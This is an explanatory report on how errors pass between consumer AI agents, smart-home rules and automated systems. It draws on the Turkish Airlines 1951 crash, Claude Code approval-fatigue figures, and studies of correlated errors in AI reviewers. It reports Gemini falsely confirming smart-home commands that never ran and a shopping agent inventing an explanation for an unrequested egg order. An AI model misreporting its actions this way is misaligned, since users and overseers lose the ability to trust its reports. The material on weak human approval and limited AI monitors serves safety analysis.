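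These influences are unrelated to the buyer's health, so an agent could choose a brand of potassium chloride because it is popular and at the top of the page, regardless of the buyer's blood pressure or potassium level. A model update can also change the choice. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

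The models were much better at following explicit requirements. When the request specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest ones almost never chose wrongly. So a shopping list that said "salt substitute without potassium" would probably have worked, if the product page listed the substitute's ingredients. The models tested were from 2025, and the mock shop had no separate ingredient pages.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied

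ChatGPT Health got 48% of the emergencies right, and shopping agents succeeded 57% of the time. Multiplying these rates to get about 27% doesn't give the success rate of a chain from health advice to purchase, because the people, tasks and definitions of success all differ. The 48% concerns the urgency of two medical conditions, and the 57% mostly concerns electronics.

Another problem is that when the list is wrong, an agent that is better at shopping does more harm, unless it also questions the list. Better data on each product wouldn't fix this. Suppose that 10% of lists contain an unsuitable product. A grocery agent that succeeds in buying what the list says 57% of the time would bring the product into 5.7% of households, and one that succeeds 82% of the time would bring it into 8.2%.

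For the salt substitute, the chance that a household ends up with a harmful order is

P(medicine) × P(exception lost, given the medicine) × P(order goes through, given both)

The first term is the chance that the user takes a medicine that raises potassium. The second is the chance that the exception disappears for such a user, and the third is the chance that the grocery agent then places the order and nobody stops it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 households, 100 might have a user who takes such a medicine, the exception might disappear for 30 of those, and 15 of the 30 might receive the product, which gives a rate of 1.5%.

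Averages over all households can't replace the second and third terms. An assistant that can see the medication list might keep the exception for the very users who need it, making the second term much lower than the average. Or those users might have longer records and more complicated diets, giving the planner more to leave out. To find out, someone would have to run the whole chain on households where someone takes the medicine and count the orders.

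### Evidence of harm from a whole chain

None of the studies and reports above documents one agent's health advice leading another agent to buy something harmful. The bromide case comes closest, but a person bought the bromide. Agents still make few purchases, so there have been few chances for this to happen.

It would also be hard to recognise. The doctors who treated the two Lo Salt patients had to discover that a grocery item was involved, and the doctors in the bromide case never saw the conversation behind it. With a chain of agents, a doctor would first have to ask about the salt substitute. Somebody would then have to trace it back through the repeat order and the recipes to a health assistant whose advice was correct.

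## What smart homes show about devices that trigger one another

Chains of consumer agents are too new to have a record of accidents, but households have connected devices to one another for more than a decade. Many of these connections are trigger-action rules, which run without a language model. In such a rule, an event (the trigger), such as the temperature passing 25 degrees, makes a device do something (the action), such as open the window. A rule can also have a condition, such as "while somebody is at home".

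People usually write smart home rules one at a time, each for its own purpose, but the rules run in the same house and can affect one another. Engineers call this feature interaction, and it can happen even when each rule works correctly. Two rules may clash, for instance if one locks the front door when the car arrives and the other unlocks it. One rule's action can also set off another rule, creating what *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls a "covert rule", which nobody wrote. In the paper's example, a resident switches on the television remotely to catch a live show on getting home. This sets off another rule, which opens a window while the house is still empty.

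### A heater and a window

Suppose a household writes the window rule in July for hot afternoons. In November it adds a second rule that switches on a plug-in heater at six every weekday morning. One morning in January, the residents leave at seven and forget the heater. At twenty to eight the room passes 25 degrees and the window opens with nobody home. If a third rule keeps the heater on whenever the room is below 18 degrees, the heater will then run all day while the open window lets in cold air.

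Each rule did what its author wanted. The heater sent no message to the window, so a message log would contain two seemingly unrelated entries, one for a scheduled heater and one for a window that opened because of the temperature. Someone could work out the connection by also checking the temperature record, but they would first have to suspect the heater.

The link exists only under certain conditions. A heater that switches itself off at 22 degrees would never cause the window to open, and neither would one in another room. The household could test both rules on a mild autumn day and find nothing wrong.

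Connections like this can be longer. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a house in which leaving home starts a robot vacuum cleaner. A motion sensor detects the vacuum, and the rules that respond to motion unlock the patio door and turn on the lights and a heater. Warmth from the heater may then trigger the windows to open. In the paper's scenario, an attacker supplies some of these rules, but a household could create the same combination by accident, since every rule is safe by itself.

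The salt loop described earlier also has a physical link, because the health assistant's advice reaches the blood pressure monitor through the user's body.

### How often rules combine

The best-known study of such rules used IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects devices and online accounts. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues analysed 19,323 publicly shared rules, which IFTTT then called recipes, in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017). They labelled each trigger and action by who could see it and who could cause it. A recipe counted as unsafe if it could pass private information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted. By this test, 49.9% of the recipes were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe under every reading of their labels.

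Those percentages describe single recipes, so they don't show how often two recipes combine badly. Surbatovich and colleagues didn't know which recipes real people ran together, so they simulated users to find out how often this happens. They drew 500 sets of recipes with each of four methods and counted the chains, including physical ones.

| How the researchers chose the set | Recipes in the set | Average number of chains |
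|---|---|---|
| 10 most popular and 10 random | 20 | 0.3 |
| Random, weighted by popularity | 30 | 1.2 |
| 20 most popular and 10 random | 30 | 1.7 |
| 30 most popular and 10 random | 40 | 2.0 |

Doubling the set from 20 to 40 recipes increased the number of chains roughly sevenfold, partly because 40 recipes make about four times as many pairs. Most chains had only two recipes. The counts are rough because the researchers assumed that any smart plug might affect the temperature, although many plugs control lamps.

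A later study by some of the same researchers, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), shows that the 50% figure greatly overstates the danger. The researchers collected the 732 rules that 28 people actually used, and an updated version of the automatic analysis flagged 57% of them. After considering what each rule was for and who could see its results, the researchers found that just over 3% could realistically expose something private, and between 8% and 9% posed a serious risk that somebody else could control a device or account. Many of the flagged rules saved information to online folders. The analysis treated these folders as possibly shared, but the participants said that theirs weren't.

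Of the 61 rules with a serious control risk, 40 were on the list because they started an automation on another service and Cobb and colleagues couldn't tell what it would do. The participants were enthusiasts from home-automation forums, 27 of them men, and the researchers examined rules one by one, so the study doesn't correct the estimate of how often rules combine. Larger homes probably have more combinations. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes the interactions in a real house with about 70 rules, which make 2,415 pairs, as too complex to work out by hand.

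### Searching for dangerous combinations

Because fixed rules are written down, software can check them before anyone turns them on. Several tools do this with model checking. They list the states the house can be in, such as "heater on, window closed, nobody home", and work out which rules move it from one state to another. They then look for a route to any state that breaks a stated requirement, such as "no window opens while the house is empty". If one exists, they can report it step by step.

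*Soteria* (2018) does this for apps on SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. It builds the list of states from an app's code and can check one app or several together. In a test of 65 apps, 35 from the official collection and 30 from the user forum, it found violations of safety and security requirements.

Each on/off device doubles the number of possible states, so twenty devices have more than a million. *IoTSan* (2018) reduces the work of checking them by examining together only the apps that can affect one another and by skipping event sequences that are unlikely to reveal anything. It also tries to distinguish malicious apps from bad design and wrong settings.

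A checker can find the interaction between the heater and the window only if its model includes the fact that heaters warm rooms. The model may also need to include how long the warming takes. *TAPInspector* (2021) points out that earlier tools treated each rule as finishing before the next began. In a real house, rules can run at the same time, and a room becomes warm long after the heater receives its command. The paper identifies nine more kinds of faulty interaction when it accounts for these conditions.

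Someone also has to state the requirements. In a survey of 447 people about tools of this kind, more than 90% wrote a suitable requirement for some situations, but nobody did for others. Participants also didn't always object to the patterns the tools flagged as faults. For example, opening a window while the heater is on is wasteful in most homes, but someone who has burned toast may want to do it to clear the smoke.

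### Can residents predict what their rules will do?

Svetlana Yarosh and Pamela Zave asked people to predict the state of a smart door lock with four features and three rules for settling conflicts between them. In one question, participants had to say whether the door was locked when a driver who had come home with a car full of shopping was still carrying bags in five minutes later. According to Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, 87% of participants answered incorrectly, and nobody got every question right.

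Participants tended to assume that a smart lock would err on the side of staying locked, which is reasonable for security but wasn't one of the rules. Because the study was qualitative and looked at how people think the lock works, the 87% is better evidence that such rules can confuse people than of how many residents misunderstand their own locks.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested 153 people on a wider range of faults. It identified ten kinds, involving timing, the order of events and mistaken expectations, and showed participants a series of rules, half of them faulty. For most kinds, participants found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it contained the fault, which is when a correct prediction matters most.

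People can see a fault happen and still fail to fix it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a simulated house. The rules were nearly right but occasionally did something wrong, such as opening the blinds while the residents slept. Participants given only the usual list of rules to edit often failed. Participants did significantly better with software that suggested repairs based on the house's history, using either events that people had marked as wrong or times when they had reversed what the house did.

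The simulator also removed much of the wait for faults to appear. Zhang and colleagues note that a rule in a real home may run only once or twice a day. A fault that needs unusual weather could therefore take months to appear, and by then the household may not remember writing the rule.

### The doll's house orders

One device can also trigger another through sound. In early January 2017, the San Diego television station CW6 reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a doll's house and cookies through her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa. The presenter Jim Patton then said on air, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'". According to BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, this reportedly caused Echo devices in some viewers' homes to activate and try to order doll's houses.

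Accounts of the incident agree on Patton's remark, and Gizmodo mentions that viewers across San Diego complained that their devices had tried to place orders. It is much less certain that any orders went through. NBC Boston reports that Patton told The Verge he wasn't sure how many doll's houses Alexa had ordered but didn't think any of the purchases had gone through. He couldn't see the viewers' accounts, so his impression doesn't settle the question. Some retellings turned the attempted orders into completed ones. Fortune (2017) wrote of "erroneous purchases", and Snopes quotes a version in which viewers found that their devices had bought the toy.

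Patton's remark described an order that somebody else had placed, but the devices apparently treated it as a new one, much as the planner in the salt example treated advice as an instruction. The broadcast reached every Echo within earshot, so a single upstream output could affect many households at once. Voice ordering was on by default, according to Gizmodo. Owners could turn it off or require a confirmation code, and Amazon offered free returns on accidental orders.

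### Home assistants built on language models

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their home assistants around language models, as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, and the new versions can do more. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that in July Amazon expanded Alexa+'s control of the home, connections to other companies' services and payment options.

In the most worrying recent fault, Gemini told smartwatch users it had carried out their smart home commands when nothing had happened. Dozens of people complained on Reddit in September 2026 that they could no longer control their homes from their watches, though the same commands worked from a phone or speaker (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). Google later said it had fixed the problem, but some drivers then found that Gemini refused to control their homes from the car (Horne,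 2026, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*).

A refused command is annoying, but the user knows it failed. If an agent falsely confirms that the heater is off, the user may go to bed believing it, and another agent could plan the night's heating on that basis. A reading from the heater itself would be a safer input for the second agent.

Other faults were more ordinary. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that Google's October fixes were meant to stop Gemini from complaining that it had misunderstood commands nobody had given. Martin Thalberg, a long-time Alexa user, turned Alexa+ off after a week and argues in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon has spoiled the simple things that used to work. That is one person's opinion, and Keverenge (2026) reports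 in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that some users were warming to Google's assistant in November after its responses became faster.

These reports describe faults in single products. They give no failure rates, and none of them involves one agent misleading another. Laboratory tests have recorded errors closer to the kind that could pass from one agent to another. *SMH-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors that four models made as agents in simulated homes. One kind was leaving a condition out of an automation, which is similar to the planner's mistake. In the interactive tasks, it made up 22.1% of GPT-5.4's errors, 9.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 6.5% of DeepSeek V3.2's and 4.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Because these are shares of each model's errors, they don't show how often a model gets an automation wrong.

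*SimuHome* (2025) tested 18 models and has separate error categories for agents that miss a contradiction in what the user wants and agents that notice it but mishandle it. *KC-Bench* (2026) studied a wider range of conflicts, including those between a user's instructions and what an agent finds in its surroundings. None of its nine models handled every kind well, and in some simulated cases the agent acted without resolving the conflict.

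### From fixed rules to agents that choose

A fixed rule that opens a window at 25 degrees does so whether the cause is sunshine or a forgotten heater, unless the rule's author added a condition. An agent could notice that it is January, the heater is on and nobody is home, and turn off the heater instead, but only if it could see both devices. If one company's agent runs the heating and another's runs the windows, each may see only a temperature that the other has changed.

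This flexibility means that nobody can list in advance what the agent will do. A model checker works through written rules, but an agent's choice depends on the wording of a request, what is in its memory and which version of the model it runs on. Developers can test the agent many times, but this gives only an estimate of its error rate. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a day, that would mean an average of one mistake every ten days. A model update could also make earlier test results unreliable. For example, a new release of Gemini changed which row of products it tended to choose from.

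Fixed rules aren't always reliable either. In September, some routines that should have run after a morning alarm didn't, according to *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). A checker can show that a set of rules is sound, but not that the company's service will run them.

An agent can also write a fixed rule that runs automatically. Software can check the rule before it takes effect, but a safety check may miss an omitted condition. For example, a check for open windows and unlocked doors wouldn't catch a rule that wastefully turns on a heater every day instead of only on weekdays. AutoTap, a research system that predates current assistants, has users state what should always or never be true of their devices, then generates rules that meet those requirements. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves.

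If the agent does decide as it goes, a checker can still treat every action open to the agent as possible at any moment. The rule "The patio door never unlocks while everyone is out" would pass such a check only if something other than the agent enforced it, such as a fixed limit in the lock. That limit would hold however the agent made its decision, and whether the mistake reached the agent by message, by sound or through the temperature of the room. But the limit is also another rule that can interact with the others in the house, and it would keep out a neighbour who had come to turn off a burst pipe.

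## Automation surprise and the limits of human attention

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its user did not expect and cannot readily explain, or fails to do something the user was counting on. *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, describes the problem. Airline pilots surprised by their automation typically ask "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

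According to earlier research summarised in *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), surprises tend to occur when a system acts without an instruction just beforehand, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. The repeat order in the salt example fits this pattern well. The grocery agent orders weeks after anyone last gave it an instruction, the user may not know that it reads the recipes, and the approval screen shows only a product and a price.

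Many automated systems also have modes, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. For example, a shopper might tap "add" to put something in this week's basket while the app is editing the list of regular deliveries.

Automation also changes what the person can do. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something goes wrong. As the machine becomes more reliable, these interventions become rarer and harder. Someone who has left the shopping to an agent for a year may be out of the habit of reading labels, which might have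 caught the salt substitute.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board published its official investigation as *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

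The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. As the aircraft approached at 2,000 feet, the left altimeter showed minus 8 feet. The altimeter system marked this reading as valid, so the other equipment kept using it. The investigators never found out what caused the false reading.

The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left altimeter. It is supposed to cut the power to idle just before touchdown, and does so when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are well extended, and the aircraft is not holding or heading for a selected altitude. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew had already extended the flaps. When they set the autopilot to descend at a fixed rate, they met the last condition, and the engines went to idle.

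The pilots wanted idle power at that moment because air traffic control had brought them in above the normal descent path, and they had to lose height and speed at the same time. As a result, the mistaken switch to idle looked correct for more than a minute.

The autopilot, meanwhile, had the correct height from the right-hand altimeter and kept the aircraft on the descent path. As the speed dropped, it raised the nose to maintain lift. It was working as designed, but this kept the aircraft where the pilots expected it to be while bringing it closer to a stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift. The other altimeter's error had affected the autopilot through the aircraft's speed, without any message being sent to it.

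The speed should have settled at 144 knots. It fell below that at about 750 feet, and 24 seconds later the control columns began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the power levers forward, and the captain took over the controls. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle.

That last step resembles a mode error. Dekker (2009) explains in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* that in an ordinary descent, the autothrottle would have switched to a mode that lets pilots set the power by hand. In the landing mode, the pilots had to disconnect it first. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full power. By then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that immediate full power would have saved the flight.

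### What the pilots could see

The Dutch Safety Board lists four signs that something was wrong with the speed or the power. The stall warning came about 100 seconds after the start of the descent from 2,000 feet.

| Time | Visible sign | Why the pilots may have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The autothrottle's mode display changed to "RETARD" | The same word can appear in an ordinary descent |
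| 60 seconds | The power levers stayed at idle after the final flap setting | The levers had been at idle since the descent began |
| 85 seconds | The nose rose unusually high | Both pilots were working through the landing checklist |
| 90 seconds | The box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed | The checklist was still under way |

The landing gear warning had also sounded several times, the captain's display showed minus 8 feet, and guidance bars disappeared from his screen. But these were signs of altimeter trouble, which the crew knew about. The safety pilot, a third pilot who was there to observe, mentioned the fault during the approach, and the captain confirmed it.

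The crew didn't know that the fault affected the engines. Their manuals didn't explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter. Dekker, who wrote his report for the Board, argues that the manuals and training would have led any crew to believe that using the right-hand autopilot isolated the problem. The crew had noticed the original error but were wrong about which systems it affected. A user who knows that a medication list is out of date may likewise not know which agents read it.

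For about the first 70 seconds, the loss of speed was expected. After that, in Dekker's account, the pilots had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the autothrottle had not changed mode. People find it much harder to spot a missing change than one that happens. Pilots don't always look at the mode display even when it does change. In a 2001 study that Dekker cites, they didn't look at it during 45% of expected automatic mode changes and 62% of unexpected ones.

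This explains the final seconds less well, because by then the nose was rising and a box was flashing. The Board says it is unclear why the crew missed these signs, but it describes how busy they were. The approach from above had created extra work, which delayed the checklist. The captain was also teaching the first officer, who was still gaining experience on the 737. The safety pilot, who might have noticed the speed, was passing a message to the cabin crew. When the captain called out "500 feet", the same display showed a speed about 19 knots too low.

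The airline also had a rule that could have prevented the accident even if no one understood the fault. Pilots had to abandon a landing in poor visibility if their preparations weren't complete by 1,000 feet. The crew's preparations weren't complete, but the captain called out 1,000 feet and continued the landing.

### The crews that coped

The same aircraft had a similar fault on each of the two days before the crash. Both times, the crew switched off the autothrottle and at least one autopilot and continued safely. The Board later learned of four more incidents that happened after the crash. Those crews also landed safely, but they may have been more alert to the problem.

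Neither of the two earlier crews reported the fault, because it did not recur on the return flight and could not be reproduced on the ground. Their corrections therefore protected only their own flights. Similarly, if someone in a household removes the salt substitute from one basket without changing the recipe, the next basket may contain it again, and a different person may be checking the order.

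Boeing had known the fault could cut the power too early. In 2004 it discussed two cases, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded they weren't a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. The design's safety therefore depended on the crew's attention. After the crash, Boeing told crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objects that asking people to watch a machine more closely contradicts decades of research and still lets a single fault start the same sequence. Boeing also planned wider use of software that compares the two altimeters, but the Board found that such software had not completely solved the problem.

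### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. In a 2010 definition quoted by De Boer and Dekker, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call the answer a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A related term, complacency, means monitoring a system too little because it seems trustworthy.

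People can find it harder to catch failures in reliable automation. Dekker quotes research for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, published in 2004, in which people were poor at detecting failures in constantly reliable automation, even after a catastrophic failure. They did well when its reliability varied, and training made no significant difference. If the same holds for consumer agents, people may watch today's error-prone agents more closely than later versions that fail once a year.

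Frequent warnings cause a different problem, called alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that need no action that they stop giving each one their full attention. Doctors, for example, override many of the alerts from hospital prescribing software. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If the software warns that a patient on an ACE inhibitor is also taking potassium, the doctor may already have ordered a blood test.

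Requests for permission can have the same effect. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

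### What a 97% approval rate means

People can approve almost all of an agent's requests and still be reviewing them carefully. If ten of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, while someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing how many of the harmful requests each person rejects, which nobody can work out from the approval rate.

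Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This suggests that people do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But plans also leave more room for disagreement than routine commands, which often have only one sensible answer. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which request was harmful. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

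The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

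Anthropic found that 62% of users had, at some point, either turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

A household that approves three baskets a week would reach 50 approvals in about four months. The testers saw theirs in a single session, so spreading them out might prevent some of the fatigue. But more attention wouldn't solve the problem with the salt substitute. The testers could have recognised the danger by reading the command, but the basket has no information about medicines, just as the pilots couldn't tell from the word "RETARD" which of the two modes was active.

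### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports, based on a screenshot Smith posted online, that his shopping agent then told him it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out".

So Smith had completed the purchase himself without catching the mistake at the final approval. The account does not explain why. He may not have looked at the cart, or he may have seen eggs and missed the quantity. Unlike the salt substitute, four large cartons would have looked odd to anyone who read the line.

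When Smith asked why it had chosen four, the agent said it could find no note explaining the choice. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs. The agent answered, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

These answers show why asking an agent about a surprise may not resolve it. A language model generates an explanation from the text it has been given, as it does any other output, and it may have no access to what led to the earlier action. The explanation that the list had been misread was a plausible guess, and Smith could reject it only because he remembered what he had written. Someone asking about a repeat order three months later might well accept a similar guess. The Dutch investigators had much better evidence because the aircraft's flight recorder had stored about 1,100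 kinds of measurement, including the false altitude.

Smith called the order a hallucination. It was an automation surprise, but there is no sign of a cascade, because only one agent appears in the story and the mistake ended with the delivery. A single anecdote also can't show how often shopping agents make such mistakes.

### Is the person the problem?

De Boer and Dekker argue that terms such as "complacency" and "automation bias" blame the operator without explaining anything. To test this, they compared two accounts of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to people trusting the machine too much and paying too little attention. Rankin, Woltjer and Field instead describe a process called sensemaking, in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until something clearly doesn't fit, and then revise that understanding.

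De Boer and Dekker surveyed 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, 180 of whom described a recent automation surprise. They reason that if too much trust were the cause, a surprise should reduce that trust, and an alarm or a colleague would often have to point out the problem. But 59% of the pilots said their trust hadn't changed, and 89% had noticed the surprise themselves. The pilots most often named a system malfunction as the cause, in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker take this mostly as a sign that the pilots didn't fully understand the system, because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. They conclude that sensemaking fits the results better than too much trust does.

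The survey supports this less firmly than De Boer and Dekker suggest. Pilots can't report a surprise they never noticed, so the survey over-represents problems that pilots discovered. The comparison of causes also seems to mix percentages of reasons with percentages of events. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots mentioned complacency or too much trust in 38 cases, or 12%, and a lack of knowledge in 19%. But 38 is 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and 21% of the 180 events. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 would be more than one malfunction per event. If the 19% is also a share of events, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge.

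The criticism still has force. The term "automation bias" would not explain why Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous commands. They might have been bored, in a hurry, or confident that nothing in a test could do harm, and each would need a different remedy. On flight 1951, more attention might have saved the aircraft, but so might a manual that explained the link between the altimeter and the engines, or a separate label for the landing mode. A company that blames inattention will probably tell its customers to read more carefully, while one that looks at the whole system might put the words about medicines on the approval screen.

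### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Pilots receive training, work in pairs and have a duty to watch the instruments. The captain of flight 1951 had almost 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737. Most people who use a shopping agent have no training, and many use it so that they don't have to watch. If experienced pilots miss a mistake, consumers will probably miss more. But the particular reasons this crew missed the mistake, such as a late checklist and a training flight, have no close equivalent in a weekly shop.

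Consumers usually have far more time to react than the crew, who had 24 seconds between the speed falling below its target and the stall warning. A shopper may have hours to cancel an order and days to return it, and most mistakes cost little. Most surprises in aviation are harmless too. The Dutch pilots had about three a year each, and 90% of those in the survey caused no undesired change in what the aircraft was doing. Home devices are an exception, because an agent's command to unlock a door takes effect at once.

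Extra time helps only if something prompts the person to use it. The pilots of flight 1951 were bound to discover the lost speed, because the aircraft would eventually stall. A delivery of 72 eggs is also obvious. But the salt substitute looks like any other grocery item, so the person may not notice the error until a blood test shows too much potassium.

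## Whether another agent can do the checking

If people approve an unsuitable product without noticing, another agent could check the order for them. The argument for a checking agent, or reviewer, has four premises:

- The reviewer notices the mistake.
- It tends to go wrong on different cases from the agent it checks.
- It has evidence that the first agent lacked.
- Its objection changes what happens next.

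### How much reviewers notice

Reviewers often miss mistakes in the material they check. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models caught 12.1% of the errors in research papers, and 22.2% when prompted to verify what they read.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested newer models on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Even the best reviewer, GPT-5.4, found fewer than 40% of the errors in an average review. Four of the reviewing set-ups found between 35% and 58% of the factual errors, but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. These figures are rough, because the scoring program could give credit for naming the right line but the wrong problem.

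The planner's lost exception is also an omission, so a reviewer that reads the recipes has to think of potassium by itself.

A checking agent may do better with a narrower question. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agents, argues that a reviewer should test details such as names, numbers and formulas rather than solve the whole task again, because its new answer can contain new errors. "Does any item contain potassium chloride?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this a good shopping list?"

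### Two agents with the same blind spot

Suppose a planner and a reviewer each misjudge 100 of 1,000 households. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer also misjudges 10 of the 100 households the planner got wrong. If they misjudge the same 100 households, the reviewer catches none of the planner's mistakes, even though each agent is right 90% of the time in both cases.

Mistakes that two agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the chance that both are wrong:

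p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. When both rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both agents wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 (always the same cases) | 10.0% |

The best-known test of independence predates language models. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification.

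On a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points in a line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases.

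Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied a single problem, and that voting could still be useful. Some supporters of the method attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misdescribing the paper. Later experiments also found shared failures, in varying amounts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which two better ones can easily outvote. But a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share,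 and a household with one planner and one reviewer has too few agents for a majority vote.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

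Adding more reviewers brings little information if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, no number of such models would be worth more than about 2.6 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes on similar tasks.

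When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. But "wrong" here means differing from the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, 21 reviewing set-ups together did better than any one of them, although they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

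Choosing a reviewer from another company does little, on average, to reduce shared errors. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 in the table are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using signals inside the models. Based on those correlations, switching families should cut shared errors by about one percentage point. In practice, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% on one measure and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% on another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of the two models probably matters more than who made them.

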